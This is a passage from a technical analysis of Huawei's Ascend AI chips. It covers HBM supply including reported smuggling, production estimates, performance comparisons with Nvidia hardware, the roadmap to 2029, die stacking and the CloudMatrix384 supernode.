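Making working samples is much easier than making hundreds of thousands of stacks. TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026) notes that Bloomberg's report on the design did not establish how close the design is to commercial production. Its connection to HiBL and HiZQ is also unclear. Huawei's roadmap calls for 14.4 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth on the Ascend 970 in late 2028, 3.6 times that of the 950DT, so Huawei must expect to have much faster memory by then. Epoch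 AI places the required memory between HBM3E and HBM4.

### Smuggled memory and the 960DT

In November 2026 The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, would mostly use memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. American rules bar both companies from selling that memory to China. Huawei had also asked some customers to find the memory themselves, according to a summary of the investigation, *Huawei tells some clients to source their own HBM, report says* (Stan, 2026).

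If the account is right, Huawei does not expect Chinese factories to make enough HBM for the 960DT. The account also suggests that the chip accepts standard stacks, since customers could hardly buy Huawei's custom memory from Korean companies.

The smuggled memory reportedly enters China inside other products, and dealers damage many of the stacks when they remove them. A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that a unit of HBM3E cost about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is one stack, the four stacks for a 950DT would cost $16,000. Epoch AI assumes the finished chip sells for around $20,000, so, to use this memory, Huawei would have to raise prices steeply or pass the cost to customers, for example by asking them to bring their own memory.

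The evidence for this is thin. The price comes from one anonymous broker, and The Information itself says the extent of the smuggling is unclear. TechRadar, which Stan quotes, complained that the report contained no shipment volumes, seizures, company names or failure rates. Samsung and SK Hynix say they comply with the export rules. But Reuters' sources support part of the account. They said in October that Chinese chipmakers were increasingly seeking HBM through unofficial channels, where it could cost several times more.

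Epoch AI made what it calls a highly speculative estimate of the volume, using the published monthly revenues of two Samsung distributors that allegedly sold restricted memory to China. It treats revenue above their usual level as proceeds from smuggling and divides it by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. At that price a 24 GB stack costs $360, which agrees with the broker's figure for 2025. At $4,000 the same stack costs $167 per gigabyte. If the distributors' own prices rose by a similar amount in 2026, Epoch AI's method would greatly overstate the amount of memory smuggled that year. Patel and colleagues believe that this particular trade had stopped by September 2025, after they drew attention to it.

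### Where the memory for 2026 came from

Epoch AI's model starts with memory and works out how many Ascends each source can support:

| Memory | Chip | Packages in 2026 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth DRAM, probably Chinese | 950PR | 750,000 | 50% |
| Foreign HBM2E from the stockpile | 910C | 430,000 | 29% |
| HBM from CXMT and XMC | 950DT, 96 GB | 240,000 | 16% |
| Newly smuggled HBM | 950DT, 96 GB | 80,000 | 5% |

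Only 16% of the Ascends made in 2026 depend on Chinese HBM. The model's estimate of 240,000 assumes that SemiAnalysis's wafer figures are year-end rates and that a chip is finished five months after its wafer is started. The memory for 2026 then comes from wafers that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was making little HBM. Without these two assumptions, the estimate would be four times as high.

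Even 240,000 now looks high for 2026. If CXMT began producing HBM3E only in November, it can't have supplied many stacks for chips that Huawei finished by the end of December. CXMT may have made an earlier type of HBM for Huawei before then, but the reports from October and November mention only samples and plans. Some of these 950DTs will probably arrive in 2027.

In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, and that Huawei would make fewer than a million Ascends without more foreign memory. Epoch AI's estimate is 1.5 million. The forecast for Chinese HBM was about right or even too generous, since 240,000 of the smaller 950DTs need 960,000 stacks, or 1.2 million with assembly losses. The forecast for Ascends was too low because more of the stockpile was left than they expected, and because Huawei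 built half of its chips with slower memory, which they had dismissed as unsuitable for leading language models and large-scale use.

Excluding the 950PR, Epoch AI's figures leave 750,000 Ascends with HBM in 2026, slightly fewer than the 800,000 it estimates for 2025. Two-thirds of those 750,000 use foreign memory. On these figures, all the growth in Huawei's output comes from the 950PR, which avoids the HBM bottleneck by accepting lower memory bandwidth. The chip helps customers with a lot of prefill to do, but it doesn't replace the missing HBM for decode and training.

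### From 2027 to 2030

The bottleneck should ease from 2027. If CXMT's wafer starts rise steadily between the year-end figures, about three and a half times as many wafers will be ready in time for 2027's chips as for 2026's. Scaling Epoch AI's 240,000 by that ratio, and allowing for Huawei's slightly smaller share, would give roughly 800,000 of the 96 GB chips for Huawei alone. Morgan Stanley is more pessimistic and expects about that many for all Chinese designers together.

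Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s with Chinese HBM alone, or roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. By its estimates, Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Huawei gets from Chinese makers, and Nvidia's chips do 2.7 times as much computing per gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 Nvidia's lead in memory shrinks to 11 times, but its lead in computing per gigabyte grows to 9 times, so its output is still about 100 times as large. The estimate for computing per gigabyte is uncertain because Nvidia has not settled how much memory its Rubin Ultra chip will have.

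Huawei does better when the chips are compared by total memory bandwidth. Nvidia's lead on this measure falls from 71 times in 2026 to 32 times in 2028. This may be the fairer comparison for decode, but the gap is still very large.

Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 2 million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30% of them for HBM. Huawei's output would then equal 12 to 18 million H100s, or 12% to 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028. This estimate is much rougher because it depends on the specifications of a chip that Huawei has not yet described in detail.

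Smuggling could raise Huawei's output, but probably not enough to close the gap with Nvidia. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese factories. That would multiply its total supply by eleven and raise its output from about 1 million H100-equivalents to 11 million, or 11% of Nvidia's. At $15 per gigabyte, the smuggled memory would cost over $40 billion. At the Shenzhen broker's price, it would cost roughly $300 billion to $450 billion, depending on whether a stack holds 36 or 24 GB.

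The 11% figure is an upper bound because it assumes that Huawei can get enough logic dies and packaging to use all the memory. The Ascend 960 should perform about as well as one H100, so Huawei would need around 11 million of them to reach 11%. If each has four dies the size of the 950's, and SMIC's defect density is 0.26 per square centimetre, that would take about 76,000 wafers a month, before any losses in assembly. SMIC would have to give Huawei nearly all of the advanced capacity that Patel and colleagues expect it to have in 2027.

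## Performance of a single Ascend chip against Nvidia's

An Ascend package comes closest to an Nvidia one when the work depends on memory bandwidth, and falls furthest behind when it depends on arithmetic. The makers' own specifications already show the pattern. Rates are in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit float | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Power (W) | First shipped |
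|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | up to about 390 | up to about 750 (integer) | none | 64 | 1.6 | – | By 2024 |
| Ascend 910C | about 780 | about 1,500 (integer) | none | 128 | 3.2 | – | Early 2025 |
| Ascend 950PR | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 128 | 1.6 | 600 | Early 2026 |
| Ascend 950DT | – | 1,000 | 2,000 | 144 | 4.0 | – | Late 2026 |
| Ascend 960DT | – | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 | – | Planned for early 2027 |
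| Nvidia A100 | 312 | 624 (integer) | none | 80 | 2.0 | 400 | 2020 |
| Nvidia H20 | 148 | 296 | none | 96 | 4.0 | 400 | 2024 |
| Nvidia H100 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 80 | 3.35 | 700 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 989 | 1,979 | none | 141 | 4.8 | 700 | 2024 |
| Nvidia B300 | about 2,250 | about 4,500 | 13,500 | 288 | 8.0 | up to 1,400 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | about 4,000 | about 17,500 | 35,000 | 288 | 22 | – | Late 2026 |

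All of these figures are makers' claims or follow from them. The rates assume that the arithmetic units never wait for data, and they exclude any speedup from skipping zeros. The 910B's rates are half the 910C's because the 910B has one die and the 910C has two of the same kind. The 910C's 8-bit rate comes from *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Huawei and the AI company SiliconFlow. It reports a prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second and an efficiency of 4.45 tokens a second for every trillion operations a second of peak computing speed, which implies a peak of about 1,500 trillion operations a second. A dash means there is no reliable figure.

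### Inside the 910C

The 910C has two identical compute dies in a package with eight stacks of memory. Each die has 24 AI cores. Each core has one cube unit, which multiplies matrices, and two vector units, which do the simpler element-by-element work between matrix multiplications.

The cube unit multiplies blocks of 16 by 16 numbers, according to Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SMC-AI*, a paper on running atomic simulations on Ascend chips. One such multiplication takes 16³ = 4,096 multiplications and as many additions. If each of the package's 48 cube units completes one block per clock cycle at 2 GHz, the total is:

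48 × 8,192 × 2 billion ≈ 786 trillion operations per second

This nearly equals the 781 that follows from Xu's figure for a whole supernode, so the chip probably runs at close to 2 GHz.

The link between the 910C's two dies is slow. Hu and colleagues give its total capacity as 540 gigabytes a second and measured 210 in one direction. A die can read its own memory at 1,600, about eight times faster than it can read the other die's. Reading from another package in the same server is only a little slower, at 170. Programmers therefore do best to treat a 910C as two accelerators with 64 GB of memory each. Nvidia rates the link between the two dies of a Blackwell chip at 10,000 gigabytes a second, enough for software to treat them as one.

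Ascend cores also require more work from the programmer than Nvidia's. They have no automatic level-1 cache, the small, fast memory where an Nvidia core keeps data it has just used, so the program has to schedule data transfers itself. The vector units work on long rows of numbers and handle branching code badly. When Liu and colleagues ported the central routine of their simulation directly to Ascend, it took 83 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds on an A800, the version of the A100 that Nvidia made for China.

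They then redesigned the algorithm so that data arrived in long, continuous blocks. Running on 2,048 Ascend packages, the new version processed about 1.7 times as many atoms per package each second as it did on A100s. The original slowdown of more than 8,000 times had little to do with the chip's arithmetic. A simulation is a harsher test than a language model, which consists mostly of the large matrix multiplications that the cube units do well.

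Epoch AI notes that Huawei's 950 adds hardware for CUDA's execution model, in which many small threads can each follow their own path. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator*, the chip can also fetch memory in pieces of 128 bytes instead of 512. Smaller fetches waste less bandwidth when the data is scattered. Both changes should make Nvidia code easier to port, though the extra hardware uses die area that could have held more arithmetic units.

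### The missing 8-bit format

The 910C can calculate with 8-bit integers but not with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). An 8-bit integer format has 256 evenly spaced values. FP8 uses some of its bits for an exponent, so its values are close together near zero and more widely spaced as they get larger. That suits neural networks, where most numbers are small and a few are very large.

The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models around FP8, which the 910C doesn't support. To run them on the chip, engineers can convert the parameters to 16 bits, which doubles the memory they take up and the data the chip has to read for each token. They can also convert them to 8-bit integers and adjust the scaling so that large values don't make small ones lose too much precision. Zuo and colleagues used 8-bit integers for R1 and report accuracy comparable to DeepSeek's own service on 16 benchmarks.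 For serving a model, then, the lack of FP8 mostly adds engineering work.

The 910C's lack of FP8 support probably matters more in training than in inference. Gradients, the corrections that a model receives at each training step, vary over a much wider range than parameters do, so evenly spaced integers represent them poorly. A developer who trains in FP8 on H100s would normally have to use 16-bit numbers on the 910C. The 910C has 79% of the H100's arithmetic rate when both use 16-bit numbers, but only 39% when the H100 uses 8-bit numbers and the 910C uses 16-bit ones.

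### When an Ascend keeps up with an H100

A simple rule, the roofline model, combines arithmetic and bandwidth:

achievable rate = the smaller of (peak rate) and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

The last term is the number of operations that a task performs on each byte it reads from memory. For work in 8-bit numbers, the rule gives these ceilings, in trillions of operations per second:

| Operations per byte | H100 | 910C (integer) | 950PR | 950DT |
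|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 168 | 160 | 80 | 200 |
| 200 | 670 | 640 | 320 | 800 |
| 300 | 1,005 | 960 | 480 | 1,000 |
| 600 | 1,979 | 1,500 | 960 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,979 | 1,500 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The 950DT is faster than the H100 on workloads below about 300 operations per byte, but half as fast above about 600. The 910C runs at 76% to 96% of the H100's speed when it can run the model in 8-bit integers, and at 39% to 48% when it has to use 16-bit numbers while the H100 uses 8-bit ones.

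Take a model with 70 billion one-byte parameters and a prompt of 4,000 tokens. Prefill needs about two operations per parameter per token:

2 × 70 billion × 4,000 = 560 trillion operations

Because the chip reads the 70 GB of parameters only once, it does 8,000 operations per byte, and the minimum time depends only on its peak arithmetic rate. That minimum is 0.28 seconds on an H100, 0.37 on a 910C and 0.56 on either version of the 950. The 950 could match the H100 if the model were accurate enough with 4-bit arithmetic.

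Now suppose that the same model is writing answers for 16 users and that each user's key-value cache takes up half a gigabyte. To produce one token for everyone, the chip reads:

70 GB + 16 × 0.5 GB = 78 GB

It performs only 2.24 trillion operations in that time, or 29 per byte, so memory bandwidth limits the speed. The H100 could generate about 690 tokens a second across all users, compared with about 660 for the 910C, 820 for the 950DT and 330 for the 950PR.

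These 16 users nearly fill the H100's memory. A 950DT has room for 128 such users, which would raise its output to about 3,800 tokens a second. Its large lead over the H100 is mostly due to how little memory the H100 has by current standards. An H200, which has the same arithmetic units as the H100 and nearly as much memory as the 950DT, could reach about 4,600 tokens a second.

All of these are upper limits because they exclude the arithmetic of attention (the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones), delays between operations, and communication. Real systems also spread large models over many chips, so the network connecting the chips may limit speed instead.

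### Is a 910C worth 60% of an H100?

In February 2025 the technology press reported that the 910C reached 60% of the H100's performance in inference (running a finished model). The reports attributed the figure to tests by DeepSeek but did not give the model, the number format, the number of simultaneous users or the response time, any of which can change the result considerably. In the roofline model, the 910C reaches 39% to 48% of an H100's performance with 16-bit numbers and 76% to 96% with 8-bit integers, so 60% is a plausible result for one early test.

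Zuo and colleagues published much more detailed results a few months later. They served DeepSeek-R1 on a CloudMatrix384 with prompts of about 4,000 tokens and compared the results with figures DeepSeek had released for its own service, which ran on Nvidia's H800. The H800 is a version of the H100 for China with the same 8-bit arithmetic but slower links between chips.

| Tokens per second per package | 910C | H800 |
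|---|---|---|
| Prefill, without reused prompts | 6,688 | 4,026 |
| Decode | 1,943 | 1,850 |

On these numbers the 910C is 66% faster in prefill and 5% faster in decode. But the comparison favours Huawei, because its engineers ran a controlled test with uniform prompts, whereas DeepSeek reported averages from a live service with uneven traffic. Zuo and colleagues also allowed up to 50 milliseconds per token when they measured the 910C's decode speed. When they lowered the limit to 15 milliseconds, the speed fell to 538 tokens a second.

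They also claim that the 910C is more efficient than an H100 running SGLang, a popular open-source program for serving models. They measure efficiency as tokens per unit of peak arithmetic. Since the 910C's peak is 24% lower than the H100's, it can be more efficient by this measure and still produce fewer tokens. An H100 with the same prefill efficiency as the 910C would process about 8,800 tokens a second.

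R1 uses 37 billion parameters, and so about 74 billion operations, for each token. The 910C therefore reached about 33% of its peak arithmetic rate in prefill and 10% in decode, low enough that better software could change the ranking. Hu and colleagues made one inference workload 1.9 times as fast on the same type of machine by replacing only the library that moves data between chips.

The 60% figure looks too low for a popular model that Huawei's engineers have tuned, and it may be too high for a customer who ports unfamiliar code without their help. A good test would have an independent tester run the same model on both chips, with the same prompts and response time.

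### The 950 against Nvidia's current chips

The H100 is no longer Nvidia's fastest chip. The B300 has 6.75 times the Ascend 950's 4-bit compute rate and twice the 950DT's memory bandwidth. Rubin has 17.5 times the 950's 4-bit rate and 5.5 times the 950DT's bandwidth.

Lithography directly explains only part of this gap. Rubin's process fits about twice as many transistors into the same area. Its two compute dies are close to the maximum size and have about twice the area of the 950's, a difference that is also partly due to lithography, through its effect on SMIC's yields. Together, transistor density and die area account for a factor of about four. The remaining factor of more than four must come from the design of the arithmetic units, clock speed, power and the share of the chip used for 4-bit work.

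On several measures the 950 is weaker than the 910C. Its 8-bit floating-point rate of 1,000 is a third below the 910C's 8-bit integer rate of 1,500. If its speed halves again from 8 bits to 16, as it does from 4 to 8, its 16-bit rate is 500, compared with the 910C's 780. The 950PR also has half the 910C's memory bandwidth. A customer whose model already runs well in 8-bit integers could therefore find a 950PR slower than the chip it replaces in both prefill and decode. In return, the 950 offers FP8, 4-bit arithmetic, easier programming and, in the 950DT, 25% more memory bandwidth than the 910C.

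Huawei sells the 950PR on a card called the Atlas 350, which falls short of the chip's specifications. The card is rated at 1,560 trillion 4-bit operations per second and 600 watts, with 112 GB of memory and 1.4 terabytes per second of bandwidth. That is 2.6 trillion 4-bit operations per second per watt, compared with about 9.6 trillion for a B300 drawing 1,400 watts.

Huawei claims that the Atlas 350 has 2.8 times the performance of the H20, the Nvidia chip cut down for the Chinese market. The H20 has no 4-bit arithmetic, so the claim probably compares different number formats. It is believable for prefill, where the H20 is very weak. But the H20's memory is nearly 2.9 times as fast as the Atlas 350's, so the H20 could be faster in decode by a similar factor. Epoch AI considers Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 a closer match for the 950PR, since it has the same 4-bit rate and memory bandwidth.

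The Chinese AI company MiniMax has made the boldest claim for the 950DT. *MiniMax says its M4 model on Huawei’s Ascend 950DT matches rivals* (Downing, 2026) reports that M4 generates 1,589 tokens a second per chip, about as many as rival models on Nvidia's GB300, a system built around the B300. But the models differ, and one that uses fewer parameters per token will run faster on any chip. MiniMax also designed M4 to move part of its key-value cache to solid-state drives, which makes up for scarce HBM. The software on the Nvidia side matters at least as much. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis measurements in which the same GB300 system produced 1,920 tokens a second per chip with one serving program and 9,228 with another. MiniMax's result is therefore poor evidence that the 950DT equals a B300, though it strongly suggests that a developer can fit a model to the 950DT.

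### The roadmap to 2029

In September 2026 Huawei brought its next chips forward and changed their specifications. ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026) gives the new figures, and the technical notes *Ascend 910* record the 2025 plan for comparison. Rates are again in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | Planned date | 8-bit | 4-bit | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | 2025 plan (8-bit / 4-bit) |
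|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | First quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 288 | 9.6 | 2,000 / 4,000 |
| 960PR | Third quarter of 2027 | 2,000 | 8,000 | 192 | 2.4 | 2,000 / 4,000 |
| 970 | 2028 | 3,600 | 14,000 | 288 | 14.4 | 4,000 / 8,000 |
| 980 | 2029 | 7,200 | 28,000 | 384 | 38.4 | – |

Shilov (2026) points out in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* that the 960PR's 4-bit rate is double the rate in the earlier plan. The 8-bit rates have not improved, and the 970's has dropped by 10%. Huawei is putting its extra performance into 4-bit arithmetic, which uses the smallest circuits. Nvidia did much the same with the B300, whose 4-bit rate is three times its 8-bit rate. These gains help models that tolerate 4-bit arithmetic but do little for training in 8 or 16 bits.

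The change does affect forecasts of Huawei's lag. Epoch AI expected the 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Ascend to come close to Nvidia's B200 of late 2024, a lag of four years. Huawei now promises that the 960PR will match the 4-bit rate planned for the 970 and arrive about a year sooner. If it arrives on time, then at 4 bits the lag will be less than three years and Rubin will be 4.4 times as fast, rather than the 8.75 times implied by the old plan. At 8 bits, Rubin will still be about 8.75 times as fast.

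The 960DT looks stronger for decode. Its memory bandwidth of 9.6 terabytes a second would exceed the B300's 8, though not Rubin's 22, and its 8-bit compute rate would match that of the H100, released in 2022. Huawei's ability to make many of the chips depends on memory supply, since it has reportedly told customers that the 960DT will mostly use Korean HBM.

SMIC's processes can't supply most of the planned gains. The 960 should use the same process as the 950, and the 970's probable move to N+4 adds only about 20% to transistor density. To raise the 8-bit rate by 3.6 times between the 950 and the 970, Huawei needs about three times as much from other sources:

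3.6 / 1.2 = 3

If the 970's performance gain came entirely from extra silicon, the chip would need about 2,400 square millimetres of compute dies, or six dies the size of the 950's. Better circuit design or higher clock speeds would reduce the area needed, but power could become a problem, because at the 950PR's efficiency a chip 3.6 times as fast would draw more than 2,000 watts.

Epoch AI calls this a packaging roadmap more than a manufacturing one. China's packaging companies are experienced, but Nvidia can use the same method. TSMC plans to make packages 9.5 times the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once in 2027 and 14 times in 2028, up from 5.5 times in 2026.

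### LogicFolding

Huawei plans to get past SMIC's density limit by stacking logic dies, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It splits a block of circuitry between two layers and joins them by hybrid bonding (copper to copper, without solder). This can fit twice as many transistors in the same area without making them smaller.

Some signals can then travel a short distance vertically instead of a long one across the die. This matters because a chip can run only as fast as its slowest path. Shorter wires also save area and power because they need fewer buffers, the small amplifiers that keep a signal strong over a long distance.

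Memory is harder to improve this way. Data normally enters a die through its edges. If a die's width and height both double, its area quadruples but the length of its edges only doubles, so arithmetic capacity grows faster than the connections that feed it. A second layer of logic makes this imbalance worse. Huawei eventually plans to bond memory directly above or below the logic, where connections can cover the whole surface.

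The first folded chip is a Kirin phone processor for 2026, which has two layers over part of its area. Huawei reports that its density is 54% higher than the previous generation's, up from 155 million transistors per square millimetre to 238 million, with 41% lower power and a 13% higher peak clock speed. The company aims for 292 million in 2030 and 400 million in 2031. The teardown of the Kirin 9030 gave only 113 million for N+3, so Huawei must be counting differently, and the two sets of figures aren't comparable. Two full layers at 155 million each would give at most 310 million, so the 2031 target needs a third layer, denser cells or both.

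An Ascend is much harder to fold than a phone chip. Suppose that the factory bonds whole wafers together and can't choose which dies end up in a stack. The share of two-layer stacks with no bad die is then the square of the die yield. At the 0.26 defects per square centimetre assumed for SMIC, folding has these effects before any losses in bonding:

| Die | Area | Working dies | Working two-layer stacks |
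|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 mm² | 70% | 49% |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 35% | 12% |
| Near-maximum size | 800 mm² | 12% | between 1% and 2% |

Under the Poisson model, a stack of two untested dies has the same yield as one die of twice the area. Two wafers of 950-sized dies would give about 18 good stacks. Testing the dies first and bonding only the good ones would give up to 50, but the factory would have to place each die individually with extreme precision. If defects fell to 0.1 per square centimetre, 45% of the 950-sized stacks would work even without testing.

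Heat is the other obstacle. A phone chip draws perhaps 10 watts and an Ascend draws hundreds, and in a stack the heat from one layer has to escape through or around the other. Huawei therefore plans to practise on several generations of phone chips before it makes a two-layer Ascend, the 990, in 2030. It should be able to get the equipment, because the main machines for bonding the layers are free of export controls. Sales figures suggest that Chinese companies are buying them. China's share of revenue at Besi, a Dutch maker of hybrid bonders, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter, though Besi has other Chinese customers too.

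Nvidia will probably reach the transistor density that Huawei is targeting for 2031 before Huawei does. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Feynman generation, due in 2028, to exceed that target, even though Huawei's own count is generous. Feynman will reportedly stack logic made on TSMC's 1.6-nanometre-class process. If both layers use that process, they will together have more than 500 million transistors per square millimetre of chip area, nearly four times as many as an Ascend 970 on N+4. Nvidia could use an older process for one layer, which would narrow the gap.

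## Linking hundreds of Ascends into one system

Huawei tries to make up for its weaker chips by using more of them. It says it wants to meet demand for computing by building SuperPoDs with the process nodes available in mainland China. Its CloudMatrix384 has 1.67 times the peak rate of Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, on 16-bit numbers. It would finish a task that divided perfectly among the chips in 60% of the Nvidia rack's time.

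Chips that share a language model have to exchange results many times for every token, and they often wait while they do. The CloudMatrix384 would lose its advantage over an Nvidia rack that never waited once its own chips spent 40% of their time waiting. Hu and colleagues put communication at 10% to 40% of the total time when many chips serve a language model, and at 30% to 45% in training. Whether the extra chips are worth having can therefore depend on the network.

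### Inside the CloudMatrix384

Each of the system's 48 servers has eight 910C packages and four of Huawei's Kunpeng general-purpose processors. Twelve racks hold four servers each, and another four racks hold only switches.

Zuo and colleagues describe two levels of switches. Every server has seven first-level switch chips on board. The second level has seven separate groups of 16 switch chips, and each of a server's seven switches connects to a different group, with one link to every switch in it. That makes:

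48 servers × 7 switches × 16 links = 5,376 links

The network is non-blocking, meaning that each server has enough capacity to the rest of the system for all its chips to send at full speed at once. Each package can send and receive about 400 gigabytes a second at the same time. A chip in an NVL72 has 900 gigabytes a second in each direction, but the older H800 servers on which DeepSeek runs its models have links of only 50 between servers.

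*从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026) reports that electrical links at these speeds start to fail beyond about a metre, so Huawei uses optical fibre between racks. SemiAnalysis counts 6,912 optical transceivers, or 18 per chip, to convert electrical signals to light and back. SemiAnalysis describes the whole network as optical, but Epoch AI describes the links within a rack as copper.

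A second network connects the 910Cs to chips in other supernodes, and a third connects the servers to storage and users. Only the main network gives all the memory in the supernode a common set of addresses, so that any chip can directly read the memory attached to another chip or to a Kunpeng processor.

Zuo and colleagues write that communicating between servers rather than within one reduces bandwidth by less than 3% and adds less than a microsecond of delay. Hu and colleagues later measured a 12% drop in bandwidth, from 170 gigabytes a second within a server to 150 between servers, and a rise in delay from 0.7 to 2.1 microseconds. They also found that a die has to use half of its 48 vector cores to reach 95% of the network's peak speed, which leaves fewer cores for computing. Their software uses a separate copying engine for some of the transfers instead.

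### Against Nvidia's 72-chip rack

The power figures below come from Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, and the Nvidia rack's computing speed comes from heise online's *Huawei competes against Nvidia with many chips*. One petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.

| | CloudMatrix384 | GB200 NVL72 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 384 | 72 | 5.3 |
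| Peak 16-bit rate (petaflops) | 300 | 180 | 1.7 |
| Memory (TB) | 49 | about 14 | 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 1,229 | about 580 | 2.1 |
| Main network, all chips, each way (TB/s) | 154 | 65 | 2.4 |
| Power (kW) | 559 | 145 | 3.9 |
| Racks | 16 | 1 | 16 |

Dividing power by the arithmetic rate gives the energy for one 16-bit operation, in trillionths of a joule (picojoules):

- CloudMatrix384: 559,000 W / (300 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 1.86 picojoules
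- GB200 NVL72: 145,000 W / (180 × 10¹⁵ per second) ≈ 0.81 picojoules

Huawei's system uses 2.3 times as much energy per operation as Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis puts the ratio at 2.5 because its figure for the difference in total power is slightly higher. Power per unit of memory bandwidth is a better measure for decode, and by that measure the CloudMatrix384 uses only about 1.8 times as much.

Shorter number formats widen the gap in energy use. The 910C can go down to 8-bit integers, at about 0.97 picojoules per operation. Blackwell chips also have 4-bit arithmetic, which should give the rack four times its 16-bit rate, or 720 petaflops, at 0.20 picojoules per operation. Heise online quotes 1,440 petaflops from the data sheet, which presumably includes a further doubling from skipping zeros. For a model that still works well with 4-bit numbers, the Nvidia rack would use about a fifth of the energy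 per operation.

### Serving DeepSeek-R1

Those figures assume that the chips run at their peak rate. The most detailed evidence of the system's performance in practice is a test that Zuo and colleagues published in June 2025. They ran the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 in 8-bit integers on 256 of the 384 packages. Six groups of 16 packages processed prompts (prefill) and a separate group of 160 generated answers (decode), so that long prompts would not delay answers already under way.

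The paper's headline prefill speed of 6,688 tokens a second per package is a projection that assumes a perfectly even division of work. The measured speed was 5,655. Zuo and colleagues list several Nvidia results for comparison:

| Tokens per second per package | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|
| 910C, Zuo and colleagues | 5,655 | 1,943 |
| H800, average of DeepSeek's live service | 4,026 | 1,850 |
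| H800, DeepSeek's controlled test | 7,839 | 2,325 |
| H100, SGLang software | 6,288 | 2,172 |

The 910C outperforms only the live service. In the controlled tests, which are the fairer comparison, it reaches 72% to 90% of the Nvidia chips' speed in prefill and 84% to 89% in decode. Part of the decode gap may come from the settings, since each Nvidia chip served 128 users at a time and each 910C served only 96.

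A stricter limit on response time reduces output because each package can serve fewer users. A package could serve 96 users at 50 milliseconds per token, 24 at 30 milliseconds and eight at 15 milliseconds. Output at the 30-millisecond limit fell to 974 tokens a second. Shorter prompts raise output because each user takes up less memory. With prompts and answers of 1,024 tokens each, output at the 50-millisecond limit rose to 2,733 tokens a second.

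Huawei and SiliconFlow engineers tested a serving system they had built themselves. The Nvidia results also date from 2025 and come from Hopper-generation chips, so they can't show how a CloudMatrix384 compares with a Blackwell rack running current software.

### Measurements from 2026

A revised version of *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* reports 2,400 decode tokens a second per package, again at 50 milliseconds per token. This is 24% more than Zuo and colleagues achieved, but under easier conditions. The prompts were half as long, and the model was better at multi-token prediction, in which it guesses an extra token in each round and keeps it if the guess is right. Zuo and colleagues had assumed that 70% of guesses would be right, while Huawei Cloud measured about 90%. Each round took 95 milliseconds and served 120 users per package, so the two success rates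 would give:

- at 90%: 120 × 1.9 / 0.095 = 2,400 tokens per second
- at 70%: 120 × 1.7 / 0.095 ≈ 2,150 tokens per second

Better guesses account for about half of the gain.

Huawei Cloud also describes handling production traffic on 16 servers, with prompts that average 13,000 tokens. Users waited 0.9 seconds for the first token and 34.8 milliseconds for each later one. That is a respectable speed for a chat service, but readers can't tell what the service costs to run without the number of tokens per chip.

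Very long prompts can fill the 910C's memory. *INDEXSERVE*, from November 2026, tests recent models that keep an index of all earlier tokens and use it to choose which ones to read. With prompts of more than 120,000 tokens, the index filled the memory when each copy of the decoding software was serving only two users, although its settings allowed 16. Moving the index to other chips in the supernode raised peak output to between 2.5 and 10 times that of three other serving programs on the same hardware. This is good evidence that the network lets chips pool their memory, but the paper does not compare Ascend with Nvidia.

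Huawei employees are among the authors of all of these 2026 papers, so none of the results is an independent test.

### Why mixture-of-experts models suit the design

DeepSeek-R1 is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its layers contain 256 blocks of parameters, called experts, and each token goes through only eight of them, plus one shared expert that every token uses. Zuo and colleagues spread these over the 320 dies of the decode group, one expert per die. The remaining 64 dies held copies of the shared expert and spare copies of other experts to even out the load.

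Spreading the experts this way makes better use of every byte the chips read from memory. The decode group serves 160 × 96 = 15,360 users at once, so in each round an average expert receives:

15,360 × 8 / 256 = 480 tokens

If a single server of eight packages ran the whole model for its own 768 users, each expert would receive only 24 tokens per round. Either way, a die reads an expert's parameters once per round. At two operations per parameter for each token, the large group performs 960 operations per byte read and the single server performs 48. A 910C needs about 470 to keep its 8-bit arithmetic units busy, so the large group removes the memory bottleneck for this part of the model.

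This requires constant communication. In every layer, each token's data travels to eight experts, at 7.5 kilobytes per expert, and the results return at 14 kilobytes per expert. Over about 60 layers, that is roughly 10 megabytes per token. At 1,943 tokens a second, a package sends around 20 gigabytes a second, which is 5% of what its link can carry but would take up 40% of a link between H800 servers.

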